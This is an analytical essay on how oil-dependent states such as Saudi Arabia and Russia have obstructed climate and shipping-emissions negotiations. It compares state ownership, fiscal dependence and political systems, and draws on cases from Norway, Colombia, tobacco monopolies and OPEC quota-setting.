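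The limits of this approach are clearest in shipping, because ships can refuel and register almost anywhere, so rules in one region shift traffic and costs to others. The EU's own rules on ship emissions remain in force while the IMO argues. The industry dislikes the patchwork, and nine shipping organisations called for a global rule before the December talks. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that island states may "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice, which has already advised that countries have a legal duty to address climate change. The court can strengthen the island states' claims, but it can't set a fuel standard.

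Coalitions also attract the countries that need the least persuading. The states that attend a conference on leaving fossil fuels are mostly importers, or small producers that earn little from fossil fuels. Large exporters lose no revenue when these states join until the members change what they buy. I would therefore put more weight on the electrification target, if governments turn it into policy, than on a roadmap. However, the target doesn't require the electricity to be clean, and about a third of the world's electricity comes from coal.

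### How much of the delay to credit to oil states

Oil states did not cause all of this delay. In shipping, the United States did more than any of them, at least in 2025, when it threatened the governments that meant to vote for the framework. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* names the United States and Saudi Arabia as the strongest opponents in December 2026. The October adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49. If all eight governments in the group that asked for consensus voted for it, their votes prevented a tie, but 49 other governments also voted to adjourn.

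Some of those had private shipping interests to protect. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* describes owners who had spent heavily on ships that run on liquefied natural gas and who sided with the framework's opponents. Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Malta wanted measures that were "commercially practical". World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the core design and a handful stood in the way. That describes the December talks fairly, but it leaves out how many governments had been willing to wait in October of the year before.

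The oil states play a larger part in the climate talks, particularly on wording. In Baku, Saudi Arabia and its allies refused to have fossil fuels singled out. Neither the final decision in Belém nor the last draft in Antalya named fossil fuels, and people involved in the talks at both conferences identified Saudi Arabia as an objector. The oil states have less to do with the stalled money for adaptation. Rich governments set their own aid budgets, and the tripling promised in Belém had no baseline because donors and recipients could not agree on one.

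Even a country that is certain to block an agreement may not be the only thing preventing it. Suppose Saudi Arabia would definitely block a strong text, and ten other countries would each block it with a probability of one in five, independently of one another. With Saudi Arabia in the room the chance of agreement is zero. Without it the chance is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. An observer who saw only the Saudi objection would think that removing it solved the problem. The independence assumption is too pessimistic, though. Governments that dislike a text often let Saudi Arabia do the objecting and would give way if it did. If the ten would object only in its company, removing Saudi Arabia would bring the chance close to one. The truth is somewhere between the two, and the record of the meetings can't settle where, because a government that keeps quiet behind someone else's objection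 leaves no trace.

Counting formal objections can also understate a country's influence. If a presidency knows that Saudi Arabia will object to a phrase, it may leave the phrase out of the draft, and then there is no objection to count. Writing about Antalya, Goodfellow asks who decided which demands made it into the final offer. Bowen's account suggests that Saudi Arabia had a good deal of say over this before the plenary opened. A count of formal objections at Antalya would include the EU's and Panama's, but none from an oil producer.

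Delaying a text also does not necessarily delay cuts in emissions. The Dubai phrase was a great success by the standards of the talks, yet fossil carbon dioxide emissions still reached new records in 2024 and 2025. If adopting the phrase changed so little, keeping it out of later texts can't have changed much either, at least in the short run. Supporters would reply that the phrase was a first step, and that its value lay in the plans and finance that were supposed to follow, which the producers then blocked. That is possible, but hard to quantify.

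The effect is easier to estimate for shipping, because the framework would have put a price on emissions from a specific date. The delay is about two years for a sector that produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. The rules would have cut only a small share of those emissions in 2028 and 2029, so the direct loss is modest. The indirect loss may be larger, because shipowners are now ordering vessels that will burn oil for decades. The climate talks as a whole have no comparable date, and estimates of how many years Saudi Arabia has delayed climate action depend almost entirely on what one thinks other governments would have done without its obstruction.

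## Does public ownership explain obstruction? Russia, Norway, other producers and state tobacco companies

Saudi Arabia owns its oil company, gets more than half of its public revenue from oil and holds no elections that could replace its government. Any of these could explain its conduct in the climate talks, but its record alone can't show which does. Ownership gives a government a direct interest in the industry's value. Fiscal dependence, the share of public revenue that comes from oil and gas, can create a similar interest even where private companies do the drilling, because the government taxes them. The political system determines whether people who would gain from climate policy can influence the delegation's instructions. Other producers combine these features differently, so comparing them provides a small test of which features matter.

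### Russia's price for ratifying Kyoto

Russia comes closest to the Saudi combination. The state holds just over half of Gazprom, the dominant gas company, and controls Rosneft, the largest oil producer. De Pryck and colleagues list Russia as the world's second-largest producer and exporter of oil and gas, and write that it has "always been a major obstructionist". That description leaves out Russia's 2004 ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, which brought the treaty into force.

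The protocol had an unusual entry rule. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%. Once the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001, the most that the others could reach without Russia was:

100 − 36.1 − 17.4 = 46.5%

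So Russia had a veto, although nobody had to agree by consensus.

The Kyoto Protocol required little of Russia. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia had surplus permits to sell. Andrei Illarionov, Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, opposed ratification anyway. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, he argued that fast growth and tougher limits later would turn Russia from a seller of permits into a buyer.

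Meanwhile Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the EU's agreement to do so. In October 2003 the EU set six conditions, and Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* (2004) notes that all were about liberalising Russia's energy market. The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, described Kyoto as a "big, valuable card" for getting the EU to soften its demands. It suggested that Russia promise to raise domestic gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, which would have multiplied them by 2.5 to 3.

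Russia and the EU reached a deal on 21 May 2004. Russia agreed to let gas prices for industry roughly double by 2010, and Gazprom kept its export monopoly. Putin said that the EU's concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Moscow's attitude to ratification, according to Space Daily. He promised to speed up ratification but mentioned "several concerns" and gave no date. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Takes First Steps Toward Joining Kyoto Treaty* reported that the natural resources ministry had approved the documents but the economy ministry wanted more study. Parliament ratified the Kyoto Protocol that autumn, and it entered into force in February 2005.

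RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported in November 2004 that most analysts linked the Kremlin's haste to ratify with WTO membership. Putin's remark is better evidence because he made the connection himself in public. It doesn't prove that he would otherwise have refused, because the surplus permits were also a reason to ratify. Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012.

This was hard bargaining rather than obstruction. Russia made demands, the EU met some of them, and Russia signed. State ownership seems to have influenced what Russia asked for more than whether it would sign, because the deal protected Gazprom.

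The timing also fits poorly with the idea that ownership drives conduct. In 2003 private companies such as Yukos and Lukoil produced most of Russia's oil. The state then broke up Yukos, Rosneft took over its main production unit at the end of 2004, and Gazprom bought another private producer, Sibneft, in 2005. Russia became less cooperative afterwards and declined a target for Kyoto's second round. But Japan also declined one, without a similar nationalisation, and both countries complained that the largest emitters had no targets.

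### The blocked session in Bonn

The president of the Doha conference adopted the 2012 package over Russia's objection, and in June 2013 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus blocked the work of one of the two main negotiating bodies. According to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, they did so because the package restricted their ability to sell surplus Kyoto permits up to 2020.

Those permits were a public stake unrelated to Gazprom or Rosneft. Governments will evidently defend assets that exist only because of an earlier treaty. Russia's claim was the weakest of the three, because it wanted to keep trading in a period for which it had turned down a target.

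In Bonn the three governments asked for a new agenda item on how the parties make decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013) records that the other governments proposed starting work without formally adopting the agenda while talks on the new item continued. Russia rejected that offer and a second one, to discuss its concerns under an existing item on the arrangements for meetings. Tomasz Chruszczow, the Polish chair, then offered a written assurance and a special group that would start on the subject as soon as the parties adopted the agenda. The G77, the EU, the United States, Japan and Australia all backed him, but Russia and its two partners held out for an item of their own, and by then the body had lost eight working days.

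The G77 then nearly proved Russia's point by asking Chruszczow to invoke a "principle of necessity" and declare the matter settled, roughly as the president had done in Doha. He refused because the rules required consensus, and announced that there was no way to start work. Singapore's delegate raised the more lasting objection that if a government could force an item onto the agenda by blocking everything else, others would have a reason to try it at every meeting.

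Grievance explains Russia's behaviour better than obstruction does, because the three governments kept to one subject, which was how Doha had treated them. Russia did reject offers that would have given it the discussion it had asked for, which is a sign of obstruction. But its complaint was specific, recent and largely correct. The parties had never adopted a voting rule or agreed on a definition of consensus. The Moscow Times (2013) quotes a Russian delegate calling the process "very sick", and *UN climate talks marred by decision-making spat* (2013) reports that many countries agreed that the rules needed work.

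The blockage mainly hurt countries that had no part in the dispute. The blocked body was supposed to prepare help for countries that had already suffered climate damage, a priority for AOSIS, the alliance of small island states. The harm was limited, though. The other negotiating body used the spare time to make good progress on forests, and governments set up the new mechanism for loss and damage in Warsaw that November. The workshops on response measures, the Saudi delegation's favourite subject, went ahead on four days of the blocked session.

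The agenda item that came out of this dispute was still unfinished at Antalya in 2026 because, for both sides, the present vague rules are better than losing the argument. Russia wants a rule that nobody can overrule an objector, while Panama and others want the opposite.

Russia also continues to complain about its treatment. At the closing session in Antalya, Russia and Belarus protested that the other parties had left them out of the new COP Bureau. They claimed a seat as European countries outside the EU, according to ABC Color's *Críticas de Rusia y Bielorrusia y confusión en la presidencia* (2026).

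### What Russia asks for now

Russia's position on fossil fuels has moved closer to Saudi Arabia's. Kommersant's *Минэкономики РФ подвело итоги климатической конференции ООН* (2025) reports that after COP30 in Belém the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, credited Russia's initiative for the absence of prescriptive measures for the energy sector in the texts. Ministers like to claim victories, so his remark is weak evidence of Russia's influence but good evidence of its intention. At Antalya, Russia sided with the Arab Group and India against wording on a gradual exit from fossil fuels. Kommersant's *Климат остался при своих* (2026) summarises Russia's argument that any cut in supply would cause shortages and worsen poverty in the global South.

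Ruslan Edelgeriyev, Putin's climate envoy, made a similar point to Interfax, the Russian news agency, during the conference. He said that with the Strait of Hormuz disrupted, talk of a forced exit from hydrocarbons would push up prices. Since exporters earn more when prices rise, the argument makes more sense as an appeal to the importing countries whose support Russia needs. He also opposed putting a number on the electrification target before anyone had worked out how to meet it.

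Russia's main demands concern trade. Kommersant's *Климат в поисках справедливости* (2026) lists Russia's priorities for Antalya as freedom to choose technologies, opposition to trade barriers and an end to sanctions on climate technology. It also quotes an expert who says the position hasn't changed for several years. In Oil Gas Daily's *World 'will suffer' without fossil fuels* (2025), a Russian negotiator named Uskov said that Russia would raise its climate pledge if it had fair trade and free flows of finance. The 2035 pledge it submitted that year allows emissions of 65 to 67% of the 1990 level, which leaves room for emissions to grow.

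This sounds like the bargain of 2004, except that the EU could then deliver what Russia wanted. A climate conference can't lift the sanctions that Western governments imposed over Ukraine, and Uskov said that a COP could not solve questions of trade and finance in two weeks. Because the conference can't meet Russia's condition, setting it has the same effect as refusing. Russia bargained in 2004, pursued a grievance in 2013 and now mostly resists any text that names fossil fuels. Its state companies were already large in 2004, so ownership alone can't account for the change.

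### Norway

The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil and gas producer, and taxes petroleum profits at 78%. Yet Norway had a carbon tax by 1991, helped broker the Dubai wording on fossil fuels, and was among the parties that rejected the Antalya text because it left that wording out.

The usual explanation is how Norway spends its oil income. The money goes into a sovereign wealth fund that invests abroad and was worth about 20 trillion kroner ($2 trillion) in 2025. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value a year, or some 600 billion kroner. If a treaty lowered the price of oil next year, less money would enter the fund, but the Norwegian government could spend almost as much as before. The Saudi finance ministry would have to borrow or cut spending. Norway relies much more on past oil sales than on next year's, so it gains less from delay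 than Saudi Arabia does.

Norway's reputation is better than its record on oil and gas. It still offers companies new exploration licences, and burning the oil and gas it exports releases roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as the whole country emits at home. Like Saudi Arabia, it counts only its domestic emissions. De Pryck and colleagues name it with Saudi Arabia, the United States and Japan as producers that pressed for favourable treatment of carbon capture and carbon removal in the IPCC's reports. Between 2015 and 2023, the campaign group Climate Action Network gave Norway a "Fossil of the Day" award at five conferences and Saudi Arabia, in its own name, at four.

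Norway plainly does not obstruct the UN climate talks more than Saudi Arabia does. But it has never had to decide there whether to accept binding limits on its own production, because negotiators have not put any forward. It has accepted wording about a global transition, and it expects its customers to buy its gas for as long as they buy gas at all.

### Colombia

Colombia has gone further. The state owns 88.5% of Ecopetrol, which produces most of the country's oil and whose taxes and dividends are important to the budget. Oil and coal are among Colombia's largest exports. Yet under Gustavo Petro, who became president in 2022, the government stopped awarding new exploration contracts, endorsed the campaign for a treaty against new fossil fuel projects, and worked with the Netherlands to prepare the Santa Marta conference. Petro's policy suggests that neither state ownership nor dependence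 on fossil fuels determines a government's climate position.

Ecopetrol changed much less. It kept drilling under its existing contracts, and in February 2025 it extended a shale partnership in Texas that Petro had publicly said he wanted it to leave. The company has private shareholders and a board with its own duties, so the president could not change its course alone. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, the company's interest and the delegation's instructions come from the same ministry.

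Colombia also has less to lose than one would expect from its export figures. Its proven oil reserves would last about seven years at current production, whereas Saudi Arabia's would last more than 70, so a thirty-year transition would strand very little of Colombia's known oil. Ending new exploration meant giving up any oil that companies might have found, but the amount was uncertain and perhaps small. It was also the policy of one president, Petro, whose term ended in August 2026. Only under his successors will it become clear whether the change in Colombia's position lasts beyond his government.

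### The United Arab Emirates

Parts of the Emirates' record suggest a public owner that learned to cooperate. Abu Dhabi's government owns ADNOC, whose chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, presided over the Dubai conference that agreed on moving away from fossil fuels. Ten years earlier, the Emirates had been the first country to ratify the amendment that created the Kyoto Protocol's second round. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the head of the UN climate secretariat applauded them for it in Bonn.

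Ratifying that amendment imposed no direct burden on the Emirates, which as a developing country had no target under it. The Dubai result is better evidence, but any host wants its conference to succeed, whether or not it exports oil. Shortly before the meeting, the BBC published leaked briefing papers that included points about ADNOC's business for Al Jaber's meetings with foreign governments. He denied using them. ADNOC was meanwhile raising its production capacity from about 4 million barrels a day towards 5 million by 2027.

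After hosting the Dubai climate talks, the Emirates voted against the IMO's charge on ships' emissions and joined the demand that any new version be based on consensus. They have large savings and a more varied economy than Saudi Arabia's, which may explain why they are easier to deal with. But their position on the shipping charge suggests that the concession in Dubai owed more to their role as host than to a change in their view of oil.

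### Obstruction without a national oil company

Obstruction does not require state ownership, because several governments whose oil and coal companies are private have also obstructed climate negotiations. Australia was the second-largest fossil fuel exporter by weight from 2007 to 2023, Canada the fifth and the United States the sixth, according to figures that De Pryck and colleagues reproduce. None of the three governments owned a major producer in that period.

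The United States has done the most damage. It refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol but kept sending delegates to the protocol's meetings, where they sometimes blocked decisions. It probably decided the October 2025 vote on the shipping charge by threatening the charge's supporters. American companies have funded much of the politics behind this through lobbying and campaigns to discredit the science, as De Pryck and colleagues recount.

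Australia won a Kyoto target that let its emissions rise by 8%, but refused to ratify the protocol until a new government took office in 2007. At COP25 in Madrid in 2019, under another government, it insisted on counting its surplus Kyoto credits towards its 2030 pledge. Russia had wanted something similar at Doha, but Australia's coal industry was private. In 2026 the Australian minister Chris Bowen was running the negotiations in Antalya and complaining that the need for consensus stopped countries from naming fossil fuels.

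Canada comes closest to an experiment because its federal ownership changed over time. The federal government ratified Kyoto in 2002 while it still held a minority stake in Petro-Canada, the oil company it had founded in the 1970s. It sold its last shares in 2004. Stephen Harper's government, which owned no oil company, withdrew from the protocol in 2011. Justin Trudeau's government supported the Paris Agreement and bought an oil pipeline in 2018. In each period, the government did the opposite of what an ownership theory predicts. However, the federal stakes were small, and the provinces own most of the oil in the ground. Alberta, which gets about a quarter of its revenue from oil, has been the most consistent opponent of federal climate policy and received a "Fossil of the Day" award from the Climate Action Network at the Dubai climate talks.

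Governments can also obstruct negotiations to avoid or delay spending money. *Who pays for the planet?* (Slavova, 2026) compared negotiations over two climate funds, one set up under Kyoto and the other under the Paris Agreement. It found that developed countries used much the same tactics in both, such as narrowing the scope and keeping the language vague. The study is a master's thesis and relies on one researcher's coding of meeting reports, but its finding agrees with the long record of American resistance to liability.

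The private-industry countries differ from Saudi Arabia in how often they change position. De Pryck and colleagues connect the worst periods with particular leaders, including George W. Bush, Trump, Harper and Australia's Scott Morrison. A delegation that obstructs for four years and then helps for four can undo much of its earlier work with each change, which Saudi Arabia's delegation has never had to do.

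### What statistical studies find

A few studies compare many countries. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) examines which countries made ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement. It uses an existing rating of 170 countries, which estimates how much the world would warm if every country made an effort similar to the one pledged, judged by the standard of fairness most lenient to the country being rated. The scores run from 1.2°C for the most ambitious countries to more than 5.1°C for the least ambitious, a group that includes Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and South Africa. The main regression covers 149 countries and explains about half of the variation.

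| Factor | Estimated effect on ambition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Oil rent, per 1% of GDP | +0.02°C | 0.02 |
| Gas rent, per 1% of GDP | −0.07°C | 0.05 |
| Coal rent, per 1% of GDP | −0.96°C | 0.37 |
| Democracy index, per point | +1.57°C | 0.42 |
| GDP per person (logarithm) | −0.80°C | 0.18 |

A positive number means a more ambitious pledge, and rent is income above the cost of production. Oil and gas rents have no detectable effect. If oil rent makes up 25% of GDP in one country and nothing in an otherwise identical one, the 95% confidence interval for the oil country runs from a pledge half a degree less ambitious to one about a degree and a half more ambitious. Coal rent appears to make pledges much less ambitious, but it averages only 0.07% of GDP, so it matters in few countries.

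Oil may still affect the talks. Pledges cover emissions at home, and an exporter's oil mostly burns elsewhere. Coal tends to burn in the country that mines it, which may be why coal shows an effect and oil doesn't. A government can also make a decent pledge and then block everyone else's decisions. Oil makes countries richer, and the regression holds income constant, so some of oil's influence may be counted as an effect of income. The paper tested two other ratings, and one showed a weak negative effect of oil. The paper's text says this was a rating of 28 countries, but its table shows the effect under a rating of 53.

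The effect of democracy is clearer but also depends on the method. More democratic countries pledged more once the regression accounted for income and the other factors, but the plain correlation is close to zero. The variables don't include ownership of oil companies.

Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, measured what governments asked for before the 2009 Copenhagen summit. They coded 43 official documents, with more than 1,600 pages of proposed treaty text, and checked the results against interviews with delegates from 56 countries. The two sources agreed more closely on emission targets (a correlation of 0.92) than on finance (0.69). Vulnerability to climate change, economic power and democracy were among the best predictors of a country's position. Democracies were less willing to commit to large cuts than one might expect, which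 they put down to pressure from industry, but more willing to pay for cuts elsewhere. They also tested the fossil fuel industry's share of GDP, but do not name it among the best predictors.

The researchers count a position as cooperative if it is close to the median of all countries' positions, which creates a problem here. The median demand was that industrialised countries cut emissions by 42.5% by 2020. Russia asked for the lowest figure, 25%, which was 17.5 points below the median. Bolivia asked for 49%, 6.5 points above it, so by this measure Bolivia was also somewhat uncooperative, for wanting larger cuts. When a country had submitted nothing of its own on an issue, the researchers used its group's position. A government that works through the G77 or the Arab Group could therefore score as cooperative while its delegates were stalling in the meetings.

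Bailer (2012), in *Strategy in the climate change negotiations*, studied negotiating conduct more directly. Economically powerful states used hard tactics more often. After controlling for wealth, she found that democracies used them less, except when domestic groups such as heavy emitters pressed them. That fits the American record. Kakenmaster, in *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, studies only non-democracies and argues that autocrats protect oil and gas income because it helps them stay in power, but do so less where other institutions can restrain them.

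None of these studies distinguishes states that own their oil companies from states that only tax private producers. Their statistics support the view that politics matters, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of ownership.

### State tobacco companies

Tobacco is a test case from outside the energy industry. Governments own some of the largest cigarette makers, and in 2003 they adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control after about three years of negotiation.

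Japan's Ministry of Finance owned most of Japan Tobacco at the time, and also regulated the industry under a law meant to promote the industry's sound development. Japanese law still requires the government to keep more than a third of the shares. In their 2006 article *Health treaty dilution*, the tobacco control researchers Mary Assunta and Simon Chapman compared Japan's proposals with the convention's final text. They concluded that Japan had won much of the optional and flexible wording it wanted. Such wording affects what countries must do. Under the convention, warnings "should" cover half of a cigarette packet and "shall" cover at least 30%, and only the 30% minimum is binding.

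Japan is the strongest case that ownership has an effect. It was a rich democracy, and tobacco brought in only 2 or 3% of its tax revenue, so neither dependence on that revenue nor autocracy explains why it tried to weaken the convention. But the United States and Germany, whose cigarette makers were private, also tried to weaken it, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Lobbying alone can evidently lead a government to take the same position as Japan.

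In China the tobacco industry and its regulator are one organisation with two names, the China National Tobacco Corporation and the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. It makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and its taxes and profits in 2024 came to about 1.6 trillion yuan, equivalent to roughly 7% of the government's general revenue. Officials from the monopoly took part in the treaty talks. China ratified the convention in 2005 but still has no picture warnings on its packets. At a meeting of the parties in 2008, its delegation argued that putting such pictures on packets showing famous Chinese sites would be an insult. If nobody enforces a treaty, a state can protect a public asset more easily by signing it and doing little at home than by fighting it.

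State ownership might also make tobacco control easier. In the title of a 2016 article, Scott Hogg, Sarah Hill and Jeff Collin ask whether it is a "fundamental conflict of interest" or a "tremendous opportunity". A private company's owners keep the profit from cigarettes while the public pays for smokers' hospital care, but a government that owns the company receives the profit and pays for the care. It also doesn't need to fear a lawsuit from its own firm when it raises taxes.

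State ownership of China's tobacco monopoly has both hindered and helped tobacco control. When the government raised cigarette taxes in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the increase and shop prices hardly moved. In 2015 the government raised taxes again and had the monopoly pass the increase on. Prices rose by about 10%, and sales fell that year and the next. The government owned the company both times but wanted different things from it.

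Thailand has used the opportunity for longer. It has a state cigarette maker, yet it banned tobacco advertising in 1992 and was the first country in Asia to require plain packets. Its health ministry and anti-smoking groups were strong enough to outweigh the finance ministry's interest. In Japan the finance ministry prevailed. Whether public ownership brings benefits seems to depend on which ministry has more influence, since the one that collects the dividend rarely pays for lung cancer treatment.

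Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests, and under its guidelines they should treat state-owned companies like any others. Parties don't always comply; China is one example. The climate convention has no such rule, which is why the head of ADNOC could preside over a COP and the Saudi energy ministry can lead a delegation.

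### Separating ownership, dependence and political system

| Country | State oil company | Budget's reliance on current oil and gas income | Can voters replace the government? | Conduct in climate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | High | No | Obstructs steadily |
| Russia | Yes | Medium | Not in practice | Has bargained, now mostly resists |
| UAE | Yes | High, with large savings | No | Accommodating as host, resists elsewhere |
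| China | Yes | Low | No | Resists on coal and on its own duties |
| Norway | Yes | Low, because of its fund | Yes | Supports global limits, keeps drilling |
| Colombia | Yes | Medium | Yes | Led the campaign under Petro |
| United States, Canada, Australia | No | Low nationally | Yes | Changes with governments |

The six countries with a state oil company vary widely in how they behave, and the three without one have all obstructed at times. Ownership is therefore neither necessary for obstruction nor enough to cause it. China owns some of the world's largest oil companies but imports most of its oil. Its objections in the talks have concerned coal, the 1.5°C goal and the duties of developing countries. It has also promoted electric cars, which reduce its own oil companies' sales. China has no export income from oil to protect, and owning oil companies hasn't made it defend oil.

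Dependence on current oil income fits the pattern of obstruction better than public ownership does. The governments that would have to cut spending soonest if oil sales fell resist most consistently. Russia fits only roughly, because oil and gas fell from about half of federal revenue in 2014 to about a quarter in 2025 while its resistance hardened. The war in Ukraine and the sanctions explain that hardening better than the budget does.

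The effect of political system is harder to separate from that of oil dependence, since no democracy in the table relies heavily on each year's oil revenue. Timor-Leste is a democracy with a state oil company, and its government pays for most of its spending from a fund built on past oil and gas sales. In 2023 it joined the campaign for a treaty against new fossil fuel projects, though it still hopes to develop a large offshore gas field. This suggests that dependence doesn't force a government to obstruct, but the evidence is limited because Timor-Leste is a small island state that would suffer badly from climate change and has little oil left.

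Most likely, dependence on the industry's revenue motivates obstruction, and a lack of political turnover keeps the policy in place for decades. Ownership has two narrower effects. It puts people who run the industry inside the government, where they can write the negotiating instructions, as in Riyadh and in Japan's finance ministry, and it influences the concessions a government asks for, as with Gazprom in 2004. The stake matters much less where another ministry or an election can overrule the industry's officials, as in Thailand and Colombia. The size of a public stake is therefore a poor guide to how its owner will negotiate. How much of next year's budget depends on the stake and which ministry sends the delegation are better guides.

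## Limits that public owners accepted: oil quotas, ozone and arms control

Governments have sometimes accepted limits on things they own. Oil exporters have cut their own output, China closed plants that made ozone-depleting chemicals, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. These governments had reasons to accept limits, but Saudi Arabia has not had such reasons in the climate talks.

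### How OPEC sets quotas

A government that owns its oil company can order it to pump less. Ownership makes this easier but isn't necessary. OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that had limited private companies' production. OPEC began assigning formal quotas in 1982, even though it decides by consensus, as the climate talks do. A veto for every member therefore doesn't prevent limits when the members expect to gain from them.

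ABP Live's *Why UAE Is Leaving OPEC* (2026) lists 12 OPEC members just before the United Arab Emirates left on 1 May 2026. The remaining 11 are Algeria, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. They coordinate with ten other producers, including Russia, as OPEC+. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026) gives OPEC+'s share of world crude oil production in 2025 as about 46%, or about 42% without the Emirates. Recent agreements have exempted Iran, Libya and Venezuela from quotas.

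According to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*, OPEC+ starts from a country's capacity, the most it could produce over a long period. The members then negotiate a baseline for each country and subtract an agreed cut to get its production target. If every country cuts by 10%, an extra million barrels a day on a country's baseline lets it sell 900,000 more barrels a day, worth about $23 billion a year at $70 a barrel. Owners therefore argue over baselines at least as hard as over the size of the cut.

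Iraq is now contesting its OPEC+ quota. The group hired a Dallas firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, to assess most members' production capacity, while other assessors reviewed Russia and Venezuela, and Iran used its own data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wants a quota of 5.9 million. Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash* reports that Saudi Arabia refused. Iraq's oil ministry denied any plan to leave and called its objection "purely technical". On 29 November 2026 the ministers accepted the assessments as the reference for 2027 baselines, but they gave countries until the end of March to dispute the figures and postponed the decision on output until June. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler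 (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, note that the group's statement, unusually, listed no quotas for the coming year.

The Emirates had the same complaint for years before they left. A $150 billion spending plan helped their state company, ADNOC, raise its capacity to 4.85 million barrels a day, while the country's quota stayed around 3.4 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). Connelly (2026), in *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?*, calculates that the Emirates used only 66% of their capacity in 2025, against 77% for Saudi Arabia and 84% for Kuwait. The gap was at least 1.35 million barrels a day. Selling that much more oil at $70 a barrel would bring in about $34 billion a year if it didn't lower the price. Tension with Saudi Arabia and the war with Iran also contributed to the decision to leave. But the more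 a government spends on capacity, the more a quota costs it, and the Emirates could have avoided much of that cost by building less.

### The 2020 cut

The largest cut came early in the pandemic, when lockdowns had sharply reduced demand for oil. On 6 March 2020 Russia refused to join new cuts. Saudi Arabia responded with discounts and raised its output to what it said was a record 12 million barrels a day. Five weeks later, OPEC+ agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, 7.7 million for the rest of the year and 5.8 million from January 2021 to April 2022. Blas, El Wardany and Smith (2020), in *Saudi-Russia oil price war ends with OPEC+ deal to slash output*, put the initial cut at nearly a tenth of world production.

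According to Enerdata's *OPEC+ agrees 9.7 mb/d crude oil production cut in May-June 2020* (2020), Saudi Arabia and Russia both had a baseline of 11 million barrels a day, while the other countries used their October 2018 output. Each then had to limit output to 8.5 million, a nominal cut of 23%. But Russia had been pumping only 10.5 million (S&P Global, 2020), so its actual cut was 19%. Saudi Arabia cut almost 30% from its April record, but much less from its level before the price war. The nominal percentage can therefore overstate or understate the actual cut.

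Mexico held up the deal for several days by refusing to cut more than 100,000 barrels a day, when the others wanted 400,000. The others eventually accepted this, and the total cut fell from 10 million to 9.7 million barrels a day. Such a refusal might have blocked the text in a climate negotiation, but here the other governments could quantify the concession and still gain from the rest of the agreement.

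The owners gained because a joint cut, like any cap on supply, can raise the price by proportionally more than it reduces sales. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell to about $20 a barrel in April and was back above $40 by the end of June. At 12 million barrels a day and $20, Saudi Arabia's output was worth $240 million a day. At 8.5 million barrels and $40, it was worth $340 million. Some of the price rise came from the end of lockdowns rather than the cut, and because storage tanks were filling up, producers would have had to shut some wells even without an agreement. *Equilibrium Oil Market Share under the COVID-19 Pandemic (2020)* models the episode and finds that most of the producers' decisions, including Russia's refusal, were reasonable from their own point of view because they differed in how well they could tolerate low prices.

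None of the owners had to give up an asset, whereas some would under a strong climate treaty. The cut also had an end date.

### How much OPEC members cheat

Each member would like the others to keep to their quotas while it exceeds its own. Suppose a small exporter sells 1 million barrels a day at $70, and a joint cut of 10% raises the price to $80. If the exporter complies, it earns $72 million a day, up from $70 million. If it ignores the cut while the others comply, it earns nearly $80 million. Saudi Arabia is less tempted because it exports so much that its own extra barrels would lower the price.

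In a 2014 study, the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC as a whole produced above its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. The nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in those members' output. Colgan also compared 42 oil-producing countries and found that OPEC members did not use up their reserves significantly more slowly than non-members, after accounting for factors such as reserves per person, investment risk and war. He concluded that OPEC does not act as a cartel and survives because membership brings diplomatic prestige.

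The frequency of cheating is the weakest part of this case, since members may set quotas low because they expect one another to exceed them. The Council on Foreign Relations raises this objection in a review of the study and says that Colgan accepts it. The Council finds the weak link between quotas and monthly output more persuasive, and notes that Colgan doesn't deny that Saudi Arabia alone can hold back oil and raise the price.

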